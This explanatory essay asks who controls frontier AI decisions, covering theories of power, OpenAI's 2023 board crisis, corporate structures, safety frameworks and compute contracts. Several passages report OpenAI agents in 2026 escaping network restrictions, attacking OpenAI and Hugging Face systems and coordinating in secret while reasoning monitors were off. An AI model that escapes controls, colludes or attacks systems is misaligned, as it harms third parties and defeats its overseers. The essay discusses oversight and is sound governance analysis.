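# Who decides how advanced AI is developed and deployed

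## Which decisions shape advanced AI, and how can we tell who makes them?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. These models are very large computer programs that can write, solve problems, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models. It runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the program while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the results improve. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from line-by-line programming. The numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and running time required.

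Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Academic institutions working without industry produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand and includes some for their historical interest or citations, so the list is incomplete and not limited to frontier models. The number of organisations that could train a frontier model is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

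The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private companies largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He also holds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. Both claims can be true, but only if "deciding about AI" covers several different acts.

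### From funding to withdrawal

Developing and deploying advanced AI involves at least eight decisions. First, investors, a parent company or a government decide to fund a model that does not exist yet. The developer then uses the money to buy or rent compute, which depends on a few suppliers. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Next, someone at the developer has to order the training run, which commits a large share of that compute to a single model. Runs at the leading companies have lasted more than 100 days.

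During training the developer also sets the model's rules of behaviour, such as which requests it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. These rules can be public. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models and gave the public six weeks to comment. One of its rules is that a model must never resist correction or shutdown. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) approve of the rule but point out that it doesn't settle who holds the off switch or who decides to use it.

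Internal deployment comes next, when the developer uses a model inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly. Outsiders see little of this stage, though it may affect them even if nothing is released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

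Release means making a model available outside the company. Developers mainly do this either by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights for others to download. Among the 95 notable models of 2025, the most common method was an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. Developers released 45 of the models this way.

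After a model is released, the developer and the organisations that use it both decide what it may be used for. The developer writes the terms of service, but the hospital or bank that builds the model into its work decides whether it may access a patient's record or move a customer's money. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the developer should keep strong powers to hold back a dangerous model, while the organisation that answers for the consequences should have the final say on each particular act. Wang works at a company and is arguing for his own control scheme, so his conclusion deserves some caution. The distinction is still sound, because a developer may know better than anyone what a model can do and know nothing about the contract, the patient or the local law.

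The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. A developer that sells access can switch the service off, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them, because other people have copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that control over anything irreversible exists only before the point of no return. For withdrawal, that point is the day the developer publishes the weights.

Public debate tends to focus on the decision to release a system, which comes late in the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and some of them may have made the release almost inevitable.

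### Starting, stopping and setting conditions

At each of these steps, a party can hold three powers. The power to start is the ability to bring about a decision, for example by funding or ordering a training run. The power to stop is the ability to prevent or reverse a decision, not just to advise against it. The power to set conditions is the ability to fix the terms on which others may act, whether by law, contract, price or supply. A party may hold one of these powers without the others. An electricity company cannot start a training run, but it may be able to prevent one by refusing to connect the data centre, or to shape one by offering half the electricity a year late.

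In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) distinguished influence from power by the use of sanctions. A party with power can threaten a severe loss, while a party with influence changes somebody's course without any such threat. An outside evaluator whose report persuades a chief executive to delay a model's release has influence, perhaps a great deal, but can't stop the release if the chief executive ignores the report. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that the distinction can blur. In their example, a young man obeys his rich uncle but could not honestly say whether he does so out of admiration or in hope of an inheritance. A developer that goes along with a government's polite request may be in much the same position.

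Formal authority can mislead in the opposite direction, since it looks like power and may not be. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts. But if he is a trained soldier who would obey any sentry, armed or not, the gun did no work. A second man ignores the order, rushes the gate and dies, and on their account the sentry has used force precisely because his power failed. A threat gives power only if the other side:

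- understands what the order requires;
- regards the penalty as a real loss;
- minds that loss more than what it would give up by obeying;
- believes that the penalty will actually follow.

A ministry with a legal right to ban a model could fail on the last point alone, if everyone expects it to flinch. A right to stop that nobody has ever used or tested is, in the words of Rosenbacke and colleagues, "a claim, not a fact". (They would attach a named person to every consequential decision.)

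The sanctions test is too narrow here because it covers only threats. A chip maker can stop an AI project without threatening anyone, by declining to sell. The relevant criterion is whether a party can settle the outcome, by threat or otherwise.

### A test for power, and what it misses

That suggests testing whether the outcome would have differed if this party had chosen otherwise, and whether the party has ever chosen otherwise.

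The first half of the test is based on the work of Robert Dahl, the political scientist who in 1957 defined one person's power over another as the ability to get the other to do what he would not otherwise do. It has to assume that everyone else's objections still stand, or every persuasive adviser will pass. If the head of testing says "wait" and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the head of testing had no power to stop it, even if the chief executive took the same person's advice last year. The second half is needed because nobody can observe what would have happened if the party had chosen differently. The closest thing to evidence is a past refusal or a cancelled training run.

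Dahl applied a version of this in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and looked for the people whose proposals succeeded. These people differed from area to area. Dahl concluded in *Who Governs?* (1961) that no single elite ran the city.

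Bachrach and Baratz replied a year later that this method counts only the proposals somebody made, while power can also keep a matter from being raised at all. Their 1963 article called this "nondecision-making" and gave the example of school administrators in a small American town who had serious grievances about how things were run. The administrators kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders and its prevailing rural values were against them. No one vetoed anything, and a researcher listing the town's decisions would have found nothing to record.

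The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that the most effective power may shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. In a later summary, Lukes (2012) stresses that power is a capacity, which a party can hold without using it, and that people subject to it may censor themselves because they expect a bad reaction.

The test is weakest when people propose only what they expect others to accept. If a regulator has reviewed forty models and refused none, it may have little power, or developers may fear it so much that they submit only models they are sure will pass. The record is the same in both cases. Bachrach and Baratz noted that this effect can also make someone look more powerful than they are. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like gets every one of them enacted, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

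Dahl later partly repaired his definition. Baldwin reports that in 1976 he rewrote it around what the powerful party prefers, which made room for anticipated reactions. The question is now whether the outcome would have differed if this party had *wanted* something else. Answering it requires other evidence, such as abandoned drafts, features that vanished before a review, or a launch date that moved after a phone call. Consistent with this, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better indicator of control than the number of outright stops.

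It is harder to say how far to follow Lukes beyond this. A theory of hidden power can explain any silence, which is a reason to distrust it. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that nobody had made the "nondecision" a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could meet all its requirements. Baldwin points out that when Lukes discussed why steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with poisonous air, he assumed that cleaning the air would not have eliminated any jobs. If it would have, the workers' silence might have been a grim but informed choice. But visible decisions also need interpretation. Domhoff re-examined New Haven in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* and judges Dahl's original study wrong on almost every key point.

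A reasonable working rule is to start with decisions on the record, and to accept a claim of hidden power only if that power has left some trace, such as a draft, a memo or a private complaint. This rule will miss some cases, but it makes it possible to show that a claim about power is false.

Control over which options are considered still matters a good deal for AI. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, the artist and researcher Daly (2026) gives the everyday example of people who can choose freely among the options on a screen but have very little say over who decides which options appear. Similarly, a public consultation on whether to release a model now or after more testing leaves out the question of whether anyone should have trained it.

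### An invented release

A hypothetical developer, Alder, rents compute from the only cloud company with enough chips free that year and sells its model as an online service. In testing, the new model is unusually good at finding security holes in software. The head of testing asks to delay the release by eight weeks. The chief executive allows three weeks and then releases the model. The law requires Alder to give a government agency thirty days' notice of a release, but the agency cannot block it. Alder's board can veto any training run or release, but its minutes record no veto.

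| Step | Power to start | Power to stop | Power to set conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Investors jointly | No single investor, as others were waiting | Lead investor, who obtained a board seat |
| Compute | Chief executive | Cloud company | Cloud company, through price and delivery date |
| Training run | Chief executive | Chief executive; board, on paper | Cloud company, through the hours it supplies |
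| Rules of behaviour | Chief executive | Chief executive | Nobody outside Alder |
| Internal deployment | Chief executive | Chief executive | Nobody outside Alder |
| Release | Chief executive | Chief executive; board, on paper | Agency, through the notice period |
| Permitted uses | Each customer | Each customer for itself; Alder for all | Alder, through its terms of service |
| Withdrawal | Chief executive | Nobody | Customers whose contracts require notice |

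The head of testing is not in the table. The three-week delay was a real effect, but the chief executive could have refused to allow any delay.

The board's entries are less certain. Suppose Alder's files show that the chief executive planned to publish the weights, learned from the directors over dinner that a majority would vote no, and dropped the plan before any meeting. The weights would have been published if those directors had supported the plan, so the board had the power to stop at least that form of release. Only the files would show this, because the minutes would record no veto.

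The answer also depends on which outcome the question is about. Suppose a rival was four months behind Alder with a similar model and intended to sell it. Alder's chief executive could have kept Alder's model off the market for good, but this would have delayed the public's access to a tool that finds security holes by only four months.

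## Who inside an AI company can approve or stop a model?

At most AI companies the chief executive decides whether to train or release a model, or picks the person who does. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace the board. But having enough votes doesn't guarantee final authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days.

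### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, could not vote on the board's membership. At the time of the crisis, the board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who came from outside the company.

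On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their majority on the six-member board to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. The directors announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no example. Safety concerns reportedly played a part (Fortune, 2026). Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Only D'Angelo, of the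 four directors who had voted against him, kept his seat.

OpenAI's employees and Microsoft had no votes on the board, but together they could leave the directors in charge of an almost empty company. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had promised them jobs and had the compute to continue their work, and the chance that they might accept made the offer worth making. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. They also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI was arranging.

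So the board had the power to dismiss Altman but not to keep him out. A board may still be able to stop a model. These directors removed a popular chief executive without explaining why. The staff might well have accepted a delay to one release for a stated reason, since that would have been much easier for them to accept than losing him.

### OpenAI since its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Stockholders can sue if the directors ignore that balance, but members of the public can't.

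The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 per cent, compared with roughly 27 per cent for Microsoft and 47 per cent for employees, former employees and other investors. Voting power isn't proportional to these stakes. The foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, attached conditions before they let OpenAI's restructuring proceed. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. It also agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. California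 must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to certain changes, such as giving up its sole right to appoint directors. Delaware obtained a similar promise of notice, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California agreement gives the attorney general no say over any particular model.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the testimony in a September 2026 update and adds that Kolter reported no pushback. This is better evidence of a power to stop a model than most companies can offer. But nobody has published which models the committee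 delayed, for how long, or why. Management also went along with both formal requests, so the committee's power has not been tested against an objection from management.

If the committee did object, it would need the support of the foundation's board, which has almost the same members as the company's board. Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group when the restructuring took effect. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI had promised that a second director would serve only on the foundation's board within a year. Ten months later, the coalition Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named one. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

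### Founders with most of the votes

At other developers, a founder can approve or stop a model. Dual-class shares let founders raise money from the public without giving up control, typically by giving the public's shares one vote each and the founders' shares ten. This arrangement has become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

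Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has a majority of shareholder votes because his shares carry extra voting rights. The company already had two classes of shares when it listed as Facebook in 2012. Meta's directors can argue with him about a model and can formally dismiss him, but he can replace them.

Elon Musk has even more control over his AI company, xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that each Class B share carries ten votes and that Class B holders can elect a majority of the board. Musk holds most of that class. He also had 85.1 per cent of all votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In most dual-class companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, though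 the founder may then retaliate. At SpaceX, Musk's removal depends on his own votes, so he can effectively veto it. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who calls this provision uncommon.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, wholly owns Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, can hold back a model, but his superiors at Alphabet can overrule him.

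### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, divides control between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which was created for the listing. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors share the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy.

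Lichtenberg explains that if the founders can't reach a majority on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the public's shares. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

In theory, the trust could install directors who would dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, over a dangerous release, but it can't give orders about the release itself. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.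 Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether the trust could block a release.

The trust has also not always had a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven seats as they stood in early October. The trust had filled three of its four seats and left one vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied three to three. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three while the seat was empty.

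Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also limiting the trust by allowing the founders to overrule it if the employees join them. Employees will receive a class of share that votes only on certain matters. OpenAI's chief executive and staff overturned the board in 2023 by threatening to leave; on this reading, Anthropic's founders and staff could overturn the trust's decision with a vote. This power might protect the company from trustees who lose their judgement, but it would also make the trust weakest when everyone inside the company is keen to go ahead, which is the case people most want it for.

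| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Who inside could overrule its chief on a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation's board; its safety committee, which has requested two delays |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, if the trust's directors have a working majority |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's management and board |
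| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody for long without Zuckerberg's consent |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody for long without Musk's consent |

### Safety frameworks

Boards rarely discuss individual models. For routine decisions, the leading developers have written safety frameworks. These list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions each company will take once a model has them.

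OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which it last revised in April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone they appoint makes the final decision. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the equivalent policy after consulting the trust. The trustees see reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before the company goes ahead, so they have some influence but no veto.

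A framework can still slow a company down. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level in cyber operations, the highest in its framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the company paused some of Astra's training and testing. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and take steps to slow training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, and OpenAI had written in it that readers should expect an update before any model reached that level. OpenAI was therefore choosing safeguards for a model that already existed. The company itself decided when to pause, which safeguards were sufficient and when to resume.

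In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, considers it a watered-down version of the first. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and requires the company to stop development at the critical level. The newer one deals mostly with models that outsiders can use and has no such requirement, yet OpenAI faces penalties in California only for breaching the newer one. The coalition's description may be biased, but it cites the clauses, so readers can compare them.

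Some decisions never reach the people named in a framework. During the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a security test on 27 June, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Those were decisions to continue, and two of them came before the attack on Hugging Face. It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee at the time.

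Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, is the best-known case of a developer restricting a finished model. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to a limited number of organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Suzuki Shoten's blog *Reading Anthropic's IPO Setup*, citing Reuters, reports that by mid-April the US government was preparing to give federal agencies a version too.

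The restriction probably cost Anthropic money, because it gave up sales to ordinary customers, at least for a time. But Anthropic also had to choose who could repair their software first. Companies outside the programme had to wait, along with their customers. A private company that can withhold a model from the public can also favour those it gives early access, as Anthropic did in April.

### Who writes a model's rules

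Releasing a model also puts its rules of behaviour into effect for everyone who uses it. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. The political theorist Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with contributions from a handful of outside experts and from the model itself. The tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it, although Anthropic had tried public input on an earlier set of principles.

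OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which its staff write and revise. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then users' requests. A bank can limit its chatbot to banking, and a customer can't undo that, but neither can change OpenAI's top-level rules.

Both companies publish these texts, which lets critics catch a model breaking its own rules. An outsider who objects to a rule can complain or use another company's model. Inside each company the usual chain of command applies, so the chief executive who approves a release can also order a change to the rules.

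### Publishing the weights

A developer can tighten a model's rules later if it sells access, but not if it publishes the weights, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to ignore the rules. A developer can lose control even if it shares the weights selectively. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

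Any one developer can publish its model's weights, and other developers cannot recall them, however careful they are. Suppose ten companies have similar models that none of them should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide for the whole group.

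The calculation assumes that publication is a mistake, which is often untrue. Published weights let outside researchers study a model, and let a hospital run one without sending its patients' records to another company. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another changes little. But the first publication of a model with a dangerous ability is irreversible, and a company can decide to do it without anyone else's consent.

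### Leaving or staying

Employees showed in 2023 that staff can overturn a board, but it is less clear that they can stop a model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, shares much of the worry but stayed at the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

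The following month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sided with those who leave. His appeal was titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The case for worried safety researchers to stay at an AI company is that somebody has to run the tests that trigger its safety framework. If they leave, less worried people will run the tests, and the chief executive will hear fewer objections. The case for leaving is that safety researchers also make the product easier to sell and lend the company their reputations, while none of them can veto a release. The choice depends largely on whether the company would find an equally good replacement. If so, resigning does the company little harm and frees the researcher to speak. Otherwise, the researcher may do more good by staying, provided that management sometimes changes course because of their findings.

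Coxon resigned days before Amodei publicly called for slower progress, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. The 2023 threat to leave worked because almost the whole staff acted together, had somewhere to go, and demanded something that also protected the value of their shares. A single departure has nearly none of these advantages. Employees who walked out in favour of slower development would be acting against the value of their shares, and they would need many people outside the safety teams to join them. A mass departure on Bengio's terms could be powerful, but no frontier developer has faced one.

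Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to protect staff who challenge a decision, and to record who overrode the challenge. The protection would resemble that on a Toyota assembly line, where any worker may pull a cord that halts production and managers may not punish them for it. Employees could then delay a model without resigning.

### Research decisions that people hand to AI

All of this assumes that a person makes the decision. Developers increasingly use AI agents to do AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

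Suppose a researcher asks a team of agents to make training cheaper. The agents try 300 changes overnight and present the best three in the morning. The researcher formally makes the decision by picking one, but the agents have already discarded 297 options, perhaps including one that saved slightly less money and left the model much easier to monitor. Bachrach and Baratz worried about people who keep a proposal off the agenda. Here software does it without intending to hide anything, because the researcher asked only for cheaper training.

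The researcher could go through all 300 if there were time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish both how long AI takes to build something and how long people take to check it. If agents produce in one day what a reviewer needs five working days to check, then after 20 working days the reviewer has checked four days' output and 16 days' output is waiting. Management can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, or let unchecked work into the next model. Letting it through requires no decision, so it is the most likely outcome when management is in a hurry.

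In tests in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on those tests. The company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Its engineers could have switched the agents off at any time during the weekend of the attack, but they did not know it was happening.

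## How much do investors, chip makers and cloud companies decide?

A developer's chief executive can order a training run only if others will pay for it and supply the chips. Those outsiders can influence the developer through votes and board seats, or by refusing to fund its next stage. Even if investors have no votes, contracts with these outsiders can commit the developer to years of payments, which it must keep earning money to make.

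Anthropic offers the most detailed evidence, because it had to publish many of its contracts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Large stakes without votes

Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic at the listing and Google held 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together these stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, but none of the shares carries a vote. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a contract also caps Google's stake at 15 per cent. Anthropic says in its filing that the shares generally become voting shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. The founders could still outvote the public investors, including that buyer.

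Competition law is probably part of the reason. Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Claude, and Lina Khan opened an inquiry into deals of this kind when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency. Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023, then gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the two companies' relationship.

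### Refusing the next round

An investor without votes can still decline to put in more money. This matters most when a developer is short of cash and few others could provide it, which gives sovereign wealth funds (government investment funds) some influence. In a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money, but admitted that the prospect of further investment could give those governments some soft power. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC later co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. No sovereign fund is publicly known to have used its money to change a decision about a particular model.

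Investors can also promise money in stages. Google pledged Anthropic up to $40 billion, and Nolan reports that $30 billion of it depends on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google can tie this money to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. If a delayed model made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose investment as well as sales. Amazon's terms don't have this effect, because its credit facility becomes available as Amazon itself delivers computing capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

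By the time of the listing, though, one investor's refusal to provide money would have had little effect. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The listing then raised more.

### Thirteen years of revenue

On 2 November Anthropic updated its filing with third-quarter results. It had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Together, these equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

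That comparison overstates the burden, because the payments run until 2045 and the company is growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives enough of the schedule to estimate average yearly payments, which can be compared with third-quarter revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
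| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 70 per cent to match the payments of the middle period, and by more to cover salaries and other costs. This is possible, since revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter alone. But growth was down from about 144 per cent in the previous quarter, and the company expects it to slow further.

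Anthropic has committed far more money to cloud companies than its customers have committed to it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds $45 billion for Microsoft and notes that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity.

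Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would raise its sales by 20 per cent, but holds it back for eight weeks. At the third quarter's rate, it would lose about $2 billion in revenue, while its compute bills would stay the same. It might lose more if customers left for a rival and didn't come back. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic can afford such a delay, but it has a strong reason not to delay releases often.

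Delaying a training run is different, at least while compute is scarce. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. If it postponed a run, it could use the freed chips to serve customers and rent fewer short-term ones. It would have plenty of capacity to redirect, since Kahn's figures for the first half of the year show $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. The long contracts would hurt Anthropic most if demand fell and it had to pay for chips it could neither use nor resell.

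The $895 billion is for future payments, and about $214 billion of it falls under agreements that someone can terminate or that still have conditions to meet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) lists some of these conditions, such as whether suppliers can find financing, sites and regulatory approval. Only about $4 billion of the $214 billion falls in the first year. The $895 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

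The figures also don't show that a supplier or investor has ever told Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic's own management signed the contracts, presumably because it wanted to grow quickly. The contracts may matter more for later managers. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors replaced the chief executive with someone more cautious, the company would still owe payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036, among others.

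Anthropic delayed the main training stage of a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is evidence that management can slow a model down. But the delay was short, and it also served Anthropic's commercial interest, because the weights are its most valuable property.

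### Lenders and the price of caution

Lenders usually have no say over a model, but they can make some of a developer's choices more expensive. Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's AI chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of rent for chips. According to Rijo, each note carries 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues it during a contractually defined "breach period". The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so after a year Anthropic would owe about $1.09 billion on a $1 billion note at the lower rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one.

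The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have arranged another kind of loan. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover part of any loss. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Broadcom's accounts as showing that Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on a deal of roughly $35 billion. Forkast puts these loans at $71 billion, which appears to include a second deal of $36 billion that was still preliminary. Since the main lenders are relying on Broadcom's credit, they have less reason than Broadcom to worry about how Anthropic is run.

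A lender can also delay a developer it has never dealt with. Radar Digital notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside money to buy chips and construct buildings. If their banks refuse to lend, the computing capacity may arrive late or not at all.

### Who could cut off supply

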